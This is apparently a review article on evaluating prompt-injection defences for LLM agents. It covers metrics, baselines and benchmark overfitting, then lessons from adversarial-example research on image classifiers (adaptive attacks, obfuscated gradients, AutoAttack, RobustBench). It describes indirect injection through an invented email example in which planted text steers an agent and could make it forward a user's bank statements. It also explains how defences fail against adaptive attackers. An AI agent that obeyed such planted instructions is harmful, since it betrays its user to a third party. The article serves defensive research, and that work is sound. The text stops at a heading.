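# Shared Baselines and Benchmark Overfitting in Prompt-Injection Defence Research

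## What a prompt-injection defence is and how papers score it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack is possible because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any accompanying documents as a single run of text, whereas an ordinary program keeps its commands separate from its data. The model has no formal way to tell an instruction from text that merely looks like one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 41 papers proposing defences up to October 2025. Such papers often report that almost no attacks succeed. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested several of these defences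 and found them less successful than originally reported. Readers therefore need to know where the scores come from, as well as how the defences work.

An agent is a language model that calls tools to carry out a user's task. For example, an agent might search, read and send email, under instructions from its developer to discuss nothing but email. If its user, Maria, types a message meant to talk it out of that rule, she is attempting direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and the developer's instructions are the target. In another case, Maria only asks for a summary of today's messages, but one of them is a florist's newsletter with a sentence asking any AI assistant that reads it to add a closing line in praise of tulips. If the summary ends with that line, the florist has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The line about tulips is harmless, but a stranger could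 use the same method to make the agent forward Maria's bank statements.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant and other systems. An attacker can plant the text on a web page and wait for a search tool to fetch it, or email it to the victim, without needing access to the victim's account.

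### The families of defence

Prompting defences change the prompt without changing the model. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material with delimiters, or transforms it, so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. A simpler method repeats the user's prompt after the untrusted text, so that the last request the model reads is the user's.

Training defences change the model itself. Developers fine-tune it on examples that contain injections, to teach it to ignore them. StruQ and SecAlign are two much-tested defences of this kind.

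A detector is a separate classifier that reads incoming text and flags suspected injections. Secret-knowledge checks, which Jia and colleagues list as known-answer detection, also flag suspected injections. The defender gives a second model a small task whose answer the attacker cannot know, such as repeating a secret string, and puts the suspect text after it. If the model doesn't repeat the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead.

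Sanitising filters remove or rewrite the suspicious passage and pass on the rest, so Maria still learns the florist's opening hours. System-level defences assume the model may be fooled and limit the damage with rules enforced outside it. One rule might forbid the agent from sending mail to an address that appeared only in untrusted text. Another design fixes the plan of tool calls before the agent opens any messages.

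These families differ considerably in the overhead they add and how they fail, so using a single number to score them all is appealing but a little risky.

### What the scores measure

Papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. They should also report benign utility and utility under attack. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes while an injection is present. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test most papers on agent defences use, counts a task towards utility under attack only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. The figures below are invented.

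| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, no defence | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| Same model, every request blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Much weaker model, no defence | 30% | 25% | 6% |
| Capable model with a decent filter | 77% | 70% | 5% |

Judged on ASR alone, the agent that blocks everything scores best, but it is useless to Maria. The weaker model also looks safe, although it has no protection, because it isn't capable enough to finish the attacker's task or most of Maria's. Debenedetti and colleagues offer this explanation for why the more capable models in their results tended to be easier to attack.

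Some real defences come close to the second row. Wang and colleagues tested eight and found that some got their security by refusing so early that they were unusable on complex tasks. They also found that in most existing benchmarks the user's prompt fully specifies the task, so a defence can ignore nearly everything the agent reads along the way with little loss of utility. When the task depends on what the agent reads, such as following a configuration file, the same defence interferes with the agent's work.

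Detectors need separate metrics because they classify text rather than complete tasks. The false-positive rate is the share of clean texts that a detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of contaminated texts that it misses. Jia and colleagues object to papers that report only the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks contaminated texts above clean ones. Anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that they can find a good one in advance.

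The false-positive rate also depends on what a paper counts as a positive. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, which guards a common standard for connecting models to tools. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its false-positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as positives and 1.51% if only blocks did. Either figure is defensible, but the same configuration referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person, which a reader could not tell from the 1.51% alone.

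### Three meanings of "baseline"

A score also needs a baseline to compare it with, and researchers use that word for three different kinds of comparison.

The most basic baseline is the undefended model, meaning the same model or agent without the defence, which shows whether the defence has any effect. Both tests need to use the same version of the model, because versions sold under the same product name can differ in how vulnerable they are. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tried 16 types of prompt-based attack on successive versions of commercial models. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time against a later one. If a researcher tested the defence on one version and the baseline on the other, OpenAI's update would make the defence look better or worse by more than eleven percentage points.

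A baseline can also be a simple defence that anybody can reproduce, such as repeating the user's prompt. In another invented example, a newly trained model lowers ASR from 40% to 4%, while repeating the prompt lowers it to 5% under the same conditions. The new method is then only one percentage point better than the simple one, and that difference has to justify the training. Comparing the new model only with the undefended one would not show how small the difference is.

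Finally, "baseline" can mean an agreed set of defences that every paper runs on the same models, against the same attacks and with the same scoring. Such a set would let readers compare two defences whose inventors never compared them. At least one part of the field has no such set. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined six published defences for the tool-connection standard and found that each had a separate evaluation and no two of the published figures were comparable. The evaluations ranged in size from one server tested by hand to a generated collection of 70,448 records.

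A shared set of baseline defences and test cases has a drawback, because researchers can design new defences specifically to beat those baselines on those cases.

### Three routes to overfitting

Benchmark overfitting means that a defence scores better on a benchmark than on comparable attacks outside it, because somebody trained, tuned or selected it on that benchmark.

The simplest way to overfit a benchmark is to fine-tune a detector on the benchmark's attack texts, or on others made from the same templates, and then test it on that benchmark. The score then reflects memorisation as well as detection skill. Evertz and colleagues measured this effect in a related task, detecting vulnerable code. Leaking 20% of the test data into fine-tuning raised the F1 score, a combined measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain was almost proportional to the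 amount leaked.

A detector can score better on a benchmark by using its recurring patterns, without memorising whole texts. In the collection used to test CASCADE, 65.6% of the records are texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone is enough to distinguish malicious records from benign ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without their wrappers and found that wrapping raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0% and cut false positives from 21.2% to 3.2%.

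A researcher can tune a defensive prompt to a benchmark without using training data or changing any model's weights. They run the benchmark, look at the failures, reword the prompt and run it again. After thirty rounds, the prompt fits those particular cases. This is easy to do in good faith because it feels like ordinary debugging. It is also hard for a reader to detect, since the paper will usually describe the final prompt and say little about the earlier versions.

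Selective publication can make a defence look better than it is, even when every team does its work properly. Suppose twenty teams each test a different defence once, on 100 cases, and each defence truly lets through 5% of attacks. Each team has just under a 4% chance of seeing at most one successful attack. If the teams' results are independent, there is about a 53% chance that at least one team can report an ASR of 1% or lower. If that team publishes and the others don't, the published result will overstate how well its defence works, even though the paper may contain no error. Only new test cases would reveal the problem, and on those the defence's ASR should be closer to 5%.

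Holding back part of the data until the end guards against training and tuning on the test, provided researchers look at that data only once. It protects much less against selection across the field, because all the twenty teams could have held back data and the luckiest would still have won.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that a defence stops everything, with no successful attack in 629 test cases, the number in AgentDojo's first version. How low must its true ASR be? If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 629 cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 629 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has shrunk to 5%:

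(1 − *p*)^629 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.0048

The statistical "rule of three" puts the bound at about 3/*n* when there are no successes in *n* cases. Here that is 3/629, or 0.48%, so a perfect score is compatible with an attack that works once in about 210 tries. That may be tolerable for Maria's summaries, but an attacker who could send 500 independent messages, each with a 0.48% chance of success, would have about a 91% chance of getting through at least once.

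The calculation also gives too low an upper bound, because the 629 cases are not independent. Debenedetti and colleagues produced them by pairing each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, with 27 goals in all. If an attack's success depended entirely on its goal, the test would amount to 27 observations, and the upper bound would rise to about 10.5%. The correct bound is presumably between the original figure and 10.5%.

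The more serious problem is that the bound covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test cases, whereas an attacker looks for anything that works. As Jia and colleagues point out, the attacker may deploy any attack and needs only one to succeed. Suppose that one way of phrasing an injection beats the defence every time but is missing from the benchmark. The bound of 0.48% is then correct for the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who uses that phrasing succeeds 100% of the time. Adding more test cases from the same source would not close this gap.

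### What security researchers already knew

Most of these problems are older than prompt-injection research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) described ten pitfalls in research that applies machine learning to security, and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and all 30 papers had at least three of the pitfalls.

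Of the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues list, data snooping is the closest to benchmark overfitting. They define it as training a model with data that would not normally be available in practice, and they distinguish three forms. In test snooping, researchers use the test set before the final evaluation, perhaps only to decide which features or algorithm look promising. In temporal snooping, they ignore the order of events, so a detector learns from attacks more recent than those it is tested on. In selective snooping, they clean the data using knowledge that nobody would have in practice, for instance by removing outliers after looking at the whole dataset. Arp and colleagues list choosing thresholds or settings on the test data as a separate pitfall, which they call biased parameter selection.

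Data snooping affected 73% of the papers at least in part. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a later version by the same group, reports that data snooping was present in full in 57% of the papers, inappropriate baselines in 20% and biased parameter selection in 10%. I don't consider the 10% figure reassuring.

 Papers often gave no account of how their authors had tuned the settings, and the reviewers gave them the benefit of the doubt.

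An inappropriate baseline, in this catalogue, means an evaluation with no comparison methods or too few of them. In one case study, Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, a network intrusion detector that feeds 115 features per packet to an ensemble of neural networks. They compared it with a textbook outlier rule that uses only the number of packets arriving in ten seconds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the outlier rule caught 99.6%. In the other case study, a neural network for finding vulnerable code detected 81.8% of the vulnerable samples, while a simple linear classifier with one-eighteenth of the parameters detected 96.3% at the same false-positive rate. Neither result makes the simple method a good defence in practice. The attack in the network recording was so conspicuous that almost any method would have caught it, and a simple baseline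 can reveal this.

These percentages do not carry over directly to prompt injection, because the 30 papers dealt with malware, network intrusion and similar subjects, and the reviewers chose them as representative examples, not by random sampling. Evertz and colleagues reviewed more closely related work: 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 in which language models were central. They found data leakage present or likely in about 65% of them. More than half of those cases are only "likely", typically because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. The 72 papers discussed just 15.7% of all the pitfalls found. Missing baselines are not among the study's nine pitfalls, so it does not measure how often researchers on language-model security omit a simple baseline.

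Arp and colleagues argue that researchers should usually assume an adaptive adversary, who studies the particular defence and searches for its weaknesses, and they call evaluation against such an adversary mandatory. More than half of the 30 papers had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

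## Image classifiers: why defences had to face attacks designed against them

Research on image classifiers had the same problem several years earlier. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers attacked 32 published defences afresh in three re-evaluations, and the claims of only two held up. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) want the rules that came out of this work applied to language models. They judge that defences for language models are tested worse than image defences were a decade ago.

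### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A classifier labels the original correctly, but it labels the picture as a different animal after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see.

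*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, even networks trained on different data. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on their own network and use it against another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this vulnerability to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, and used that explanation to derive a fast way to produce such images.

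"Very slightly" needs a number, or nobody can test a defence. Researchers usually put each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change every value by at most a fixed amount, ε (epsilon):

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. A common choice is ε = 0.031, about eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Other versions limit the number of pixels changed or the overall distance between the two images. The score is accuracy under attack, the share of test images the model still labels correctly after the attacker alters them within the limit. Unlike with ASR, a higher score is better.

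Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this limit matches real threats poorly, since someone writing malware doesn't care how much the file changes as long as the program still does its damage. The florist who writes to Maria's assistant has no such limit either. But the limit defines exactly what the attacker may do, so a single successful attack within it indisputably counts against the defence.

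Accuracy under attack is a worst-case measure, and nobody can check every image within the limit, so testers have to search for images that the model gets wrong. They usually follow the gradient, which shows, for each pixel, the direction of change that most increases the model's error. The attack program takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats this, perhaps hundreds of times. Finding an image that the model gets wrong proves a failure, but finding none can mean either that the model is robust there or that the search was poor. A weak attack therefore makes any defence look good, and measured accuracy is only an upper limit on true accuracy under attack.

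### Ten detectors, 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Like prompt-injection detectors for text, these image detectors flagged suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tried three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know a detector was present, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but had no access to the trained detector.

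Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. One detector, which read the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The attacker treated the classifier and detector as a single network with one extra possible answer, "adversarial", and searched for an image that got the wrong label without triggering that answer. One detector had caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. The informed attacker beat it every time and had to alter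 the images only about 10% more than with no detector. Hiding the trained detector hardly helped, because an attacker who trained a copy on separate data succeeded 98% of the time.

One of the ten defences looked for unusual activity in the components of an image that normally vary least. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this worked against an attacker unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner traced the signal to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which the attacks had raised slightly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the difference vanished. This is a clear case of benchmark overfitting that happened without any cheating.

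Another defence looked strong because it was compared with a weak baseline. It reduced each image of a digit to 25 numbers before classifying it, which made a simple network nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network working on the full image. Almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool than the defended network, even without a defence.

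The detector that did best ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to it failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. A team testing its own defence might well have stopped there and truthfully reported that it had tried an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner instead investigated the failure, found that the objective for their search was badly scaled, and replaced it with one that averaged over many random versions of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. The defence forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them.

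### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

By the following year, researchers had begun to test routinely against strong gradient-based attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none gave a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

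A defence obfuscates gradients when it deprives the attack program of a useful direction to move in, while leaving the harmful images where they were. Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The steps are these:

1. The attack program asks how the error would change if the pixel rose from 0.66 to 0.67. The code stays the same, so the error does too, and the program learns nothing.
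2. A larger change, from 0.66 to 0.71, adds another one to the code. The network may well respond to that, but the gradient gives no hint of it.
3. The search wanders or stalls, and the tester records a high accuracy under attack.
4. An attacker who knows about the encoding runs the image through the real defence, but calculates the gradient as if the staircase were a smooth ramp. The resulting directions are slightly wrong and quite good enough.

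A network using this encoding kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against the original authors' attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% against an attack using the ramp.

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences spoil the gradient, each with its own remedy.

| What goes wrong | Example | The attackers' remedy | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | Thermometer encoding | Substitute a smooth function when calculating the gradient | 50% | 0% |
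| The gradient changes at random | Resizing and padding each image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| The gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes over a long calculation | PixelDefend, which "cleans" each image with a generative model | Bypass the cleaning step when calculating the gradient | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the random-resizing defence dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, but the attack turned out to be feasible.

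A tester can often notice the problem without knowing its cause, because a broken search produces results that make no sense. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still fails sometimes.
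- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the attacker's success.

The second sign appeared in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding. The strongest version of the defence, which also included training on attacks, kept 80% accuracy against an attack that could see inside the network, but only 67% against adversarial images made for a different network. The attacker with less information did better, which should have been a warning. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence with none of these signs may still be weak.

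### Why adversarial training held up

The two defences that kept their claims were both forms of adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an early version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a contest between two sides:

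choose weights θ to minimise the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ that maximises the model's error on image x with correct label y. The outer part represents the developer, who adjusts the weights so that even this worst change causes little error. In practice, a many-step gradient search approximates the perfect attacker.

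Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for this method at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The other defence whose claim held up, a variant that needs less compute, kept only 15% accuracy at about half that limit. Its claim held because its developers had run a strong attack themselves and reported only 16%.

Adversarial training adds nothing that would confuse an attack program. The gradients still guide the attacks, which succeed on many images, so there is less reason to suspect that a better search would change the result. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for the warning signs above. And they had trained their model against a strong attack, because a model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks.

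The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under attack when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, using an attack that worked poorly against the encoding. The attack by Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%. That is well above the score of an undefended network, which is close to zero, but 17 percentage points below that of adversarial training alone, which had in effect become a baseline defence. Adding the encoding had therefore made the network less robust.

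Even so, a model with 47% accuracy misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. The method was also hard to apply to large image collections at the time, and Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of limit gives only limited protection under another.

### The rules for testing a defence

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues gathered this experience into principles and a checklist. It begins with the threat model, which should state the attacker's goals, what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. Athalye and colleagues had already given 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access as an example of a proper claim. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a claim. Someone who breaks a defence by making larger changes than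 the claim covers may still have learned something useful.

The guide's second principle is that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defence may likewise keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

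The same test distinguishes between some of the prompt-injection defences. A defender can keep the string in a secret-knowledge check secret if they draw a new one each time. The wording of a defensive prompt is a poor secret, because it is part of the design and a user may get the model to repeat it.

The main evaluation should therefore use adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues regard a defence's success against existing attacks as necessary but of very limited value, because researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences. They see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The 2017 paper included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even this test, and the guide records regret that the paper did not make this explicit.

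To check that an attack has searched thoroughly, a tester can look for the five warning signs and also give the attack more steps and more random starting points. If the accuracy keeps falling, the search had not finished. The remaining rule is to release the code. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study, even after asking the authors, so they had to rebuild those defences before attacking them. In 2018, four of the nine defences had complete public code.

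### Adaptive attacks that were not strong enough, 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that researchers had adopted the rules. They reported that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" is a little generous, since their own notes on thirteen papers record two with no adaptive evaluation and another with no explicit one. All thirteen teams had released their code or supplied it on request.

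Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences. They had picked them from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. However, they reported every defence they initially selected, and the researchers behind twelve of the defences confirmed that the new results were accurate. Six of the thirteen show the range of outcomes. The figures are accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 0.031 for the rest.

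| Defence | Original result | New result | Fault in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Left out attacks that work from the model's outputs alone |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | An unstable calculation spoiled the gradient |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | Stopped the search after ten steps |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 44% | Averaged several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradient |
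| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the defence's randomness at each step |
| Asymmetrical training, generative version | 55% | 37% | Pursued an objective that it could meet without changing the model's answer |

Some of these faults are simple. The diverse ensemble, a set of networks trained to disagree in their wrong answers, seemed robust mostly because the original attack stopped too early. When Tramèr and colleagues made that attack's steps three times larger, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from ten to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points brought accuracy down to 7%, and a different kind of search reduced it to zero.

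The paper on error-correcting codes reported that its defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, and wrongly took the downward slope of the curve as evidence of real robustness. An attacker allowed to change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey. A classifier has to give all these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most about 10% of the time. The attack used to test the defence must therefore have been broken, since accuracy stayed near 40%.

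The asymmetrical-training paper is harder to criticise. Tramèr and colleagues thought its evaluation was done right, and at first expected the defence to survive. But the adaptive attack had a flawed objective. It rewarded raising the score of a wrong class, which the search could do by raising every class's score equally, leaving the answer unchanged. Correcting this lowered the defence's result from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. ME-Net also ended up below adversarial training alone, and Mixup inference ended up barely above the 42.5% that the same model achieved without it.

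Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. They conclude that people had used the existing tools badly, and in particular that authors often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. That seems right, but motive was also a problem. The guide had asked authors to switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as possible to break what they had just built, but somebody who has spent a year on a defence and has a paper to submit is not its most determined attacker. The rules did make such failures much easier to expose, because stated limits and released code let an outsider rerun the original attack and see where it went wrong.

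Designing a separate attack for each defence makes defences hard to compare, because a difference between two scores may reflect the skill of the attackers. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) counts the 2019 checklist among the most effective procedures available, but objects that it relies mainly on human experience, so doubt remains whether its results represent true robustness. Using the same automated attack on every defence would remove that dependence. However, Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They could compare their results with those of AutoAttack, a ready-made set of attacks published the same year as their paper, on four of the thirteen defences they studied. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of those four, both of which they had broken completely.

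## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a shared attack and a shared ranking

AutoAttack is a program that runs the same four attacks, with the same settings, on any image classifier. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even teams trying to follow the 2019 guide could test their defences badly, which they attributed to the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defence. Later in 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, began ranking defences by their AutoAttack results. AutoAttack and RobustBench gave image researchers an agreed way to compare defences, which prompt-injection research lacks.

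### Four attacks with no settings to choose

The most popular attack at the time was projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step search that trims any change larger than ε. Its result depends heavily on the step size, which the user has to choose.

Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it goes:

1. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range.
2. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it counts how many recent steps increased the model's error.
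3. If fewer than 75% did, it halves the step size. It also does so if the search has stopped improving on its best result.
4. After each halving it goes back to the best image so far and continues from there.

The tester then has only the number of steps left to choose, and AutoAttack fixes this at 100.

PGD has another weakness, which lies in how it measures error. The usual measure is cross-entropy, and when a model is almost certain of the right answer its gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this by accident. Multiplying all the model's output scores by a large constant changes none of its answers but can wipe out the gradient. Croce and Hein found a published model with zeros almost everywhere in its gradient, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again. They proposed a measure that ignores such scaling:

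DLR = −(z_correct − z_rival) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_correct is the score of the correct class, z_rival is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If a model gives "cat" 8, "dog" 6 and "frog" 4 for a picture of a cat, the DLR is −(8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the DLR at −0.5. A positive value means the model now gives a wrong answer.

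AutoAttack first runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, then with a version of the DLR loss that pushes each image towards nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's output scores and makes up to 5,000 queries. It doesn't use gradients, so obfuscated gradients don't affect it.

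An image counts in a defence's favour only if the defence survives all four attacks on it. An attacker needs only one success, so an average over the attacks has no useful meaning here. One network with the k-Winners-Take-All defence kept 39.99% accuracy against the first attack, 32.34% against the second, 79.28% against FAB and 20.44% against Square Attack. FAB did not lower accuracy at all, since the network also scored 79.28% on clean images. The four figures average 43%, but the combined result was 18.50%. This was lower than for any single attack because the others broke some images that Square Attack had missed.

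### Results for 49 published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and measured lower accuracy than reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight, although for most it was under seven. Accuracy for the remaining model differed from the reported figure by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. All nine randomised defences also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than ten points. AutoAttack needed adjustments for these defences, such as averaging the gradient over 20 calculations.

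The order of the defences changed as well. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the one with the highest reported accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and ranked 17th. A model with a reported 62.5% moved from third to first, with 59.53%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which had become the standard baseline defence, dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Seven models with higher reported scores than Mądry's ended up below it.

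Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become the minimal test for any new defence, supplemented by attacks tailored to that defence.

### The rules of RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the leaderboard, which fixes a threat model for each ranking. The attacker knows the model completely and may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Separate rankings cover attacks limited by the overall distance between the original and altered images, and ordinary damage such as blur, without an attacker.

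RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradients are zero, such as those that round their inputs to a few levels. Thermometer encoding belongs here.
- Models with random components, because they can give different answers to the same image and because randomness makes standard attacks much weaker.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because calculating a gradient through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

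According to Croce and colleagues, defences of these kinds often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and each needs an attack built by hand. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test. The exclusions seem the right choice, but they limit what the ranking covers, because a standard attack could produce trustworthy scores only after the organisers had removed the defences most likely to defeat it.

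The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting developers' figures. Developers must supply a public paper and the trained model, though RobustBench can temporarily list a score as "unverified" without the model. Anyone may submit a stronger attack. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack result beside the lowest accuracy found under any attack, and it ranks models by the lower figure. Croce and colleagues say they included outside attacks to stop new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks from the community and received too few.

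AutoAttack also checks automatically for one of the warning signs from the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve, the program warns that its result may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues added the warning after studying the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one cut the network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

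The other part of the project is the Model Zoo, a collection of more than 80 trained models that researchers can load with two lines of code. It helps people who design attacks as much as those who design defences. Researchers had been testing new attacks on the same two well-known defences, and on one of them the best attack beat the second-best by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to those two models.

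### Six years of scores

The strongest CIFAR-10 model on the list from October 2020, when the RobustBench paper appeared, has an accuracy of 65.87% under attack. In April 2026 RobustBench listed 98 robust models, and the leader had 73.71%, a gain of just under eight points. Both models use adversarial training, and the newer one also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The leader and the newest entries on the list all date from 2024, so the lack of a later record may reflect fewer submissions as well as slower progress.

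AutoAttack remained in use in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool, but researchers don't always run all of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's for the same models. Testing this way is harmless when every model in a comparison gets the same treatment, but it matters to anyone who places such a score in the public ranking, where the fourth and fifth models are only 0.38 points apart.

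The ranking has few undefended models for comparison. The CIFAR-10 list ends with a single ordinary network, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises this gap and adds ordinary reference models to show how much accuracy on clean images each defence gives up. Reporting benign utility beside ASR serves the same purpose in prompt-injection research.

### Whether defences came to fit AutoAttack

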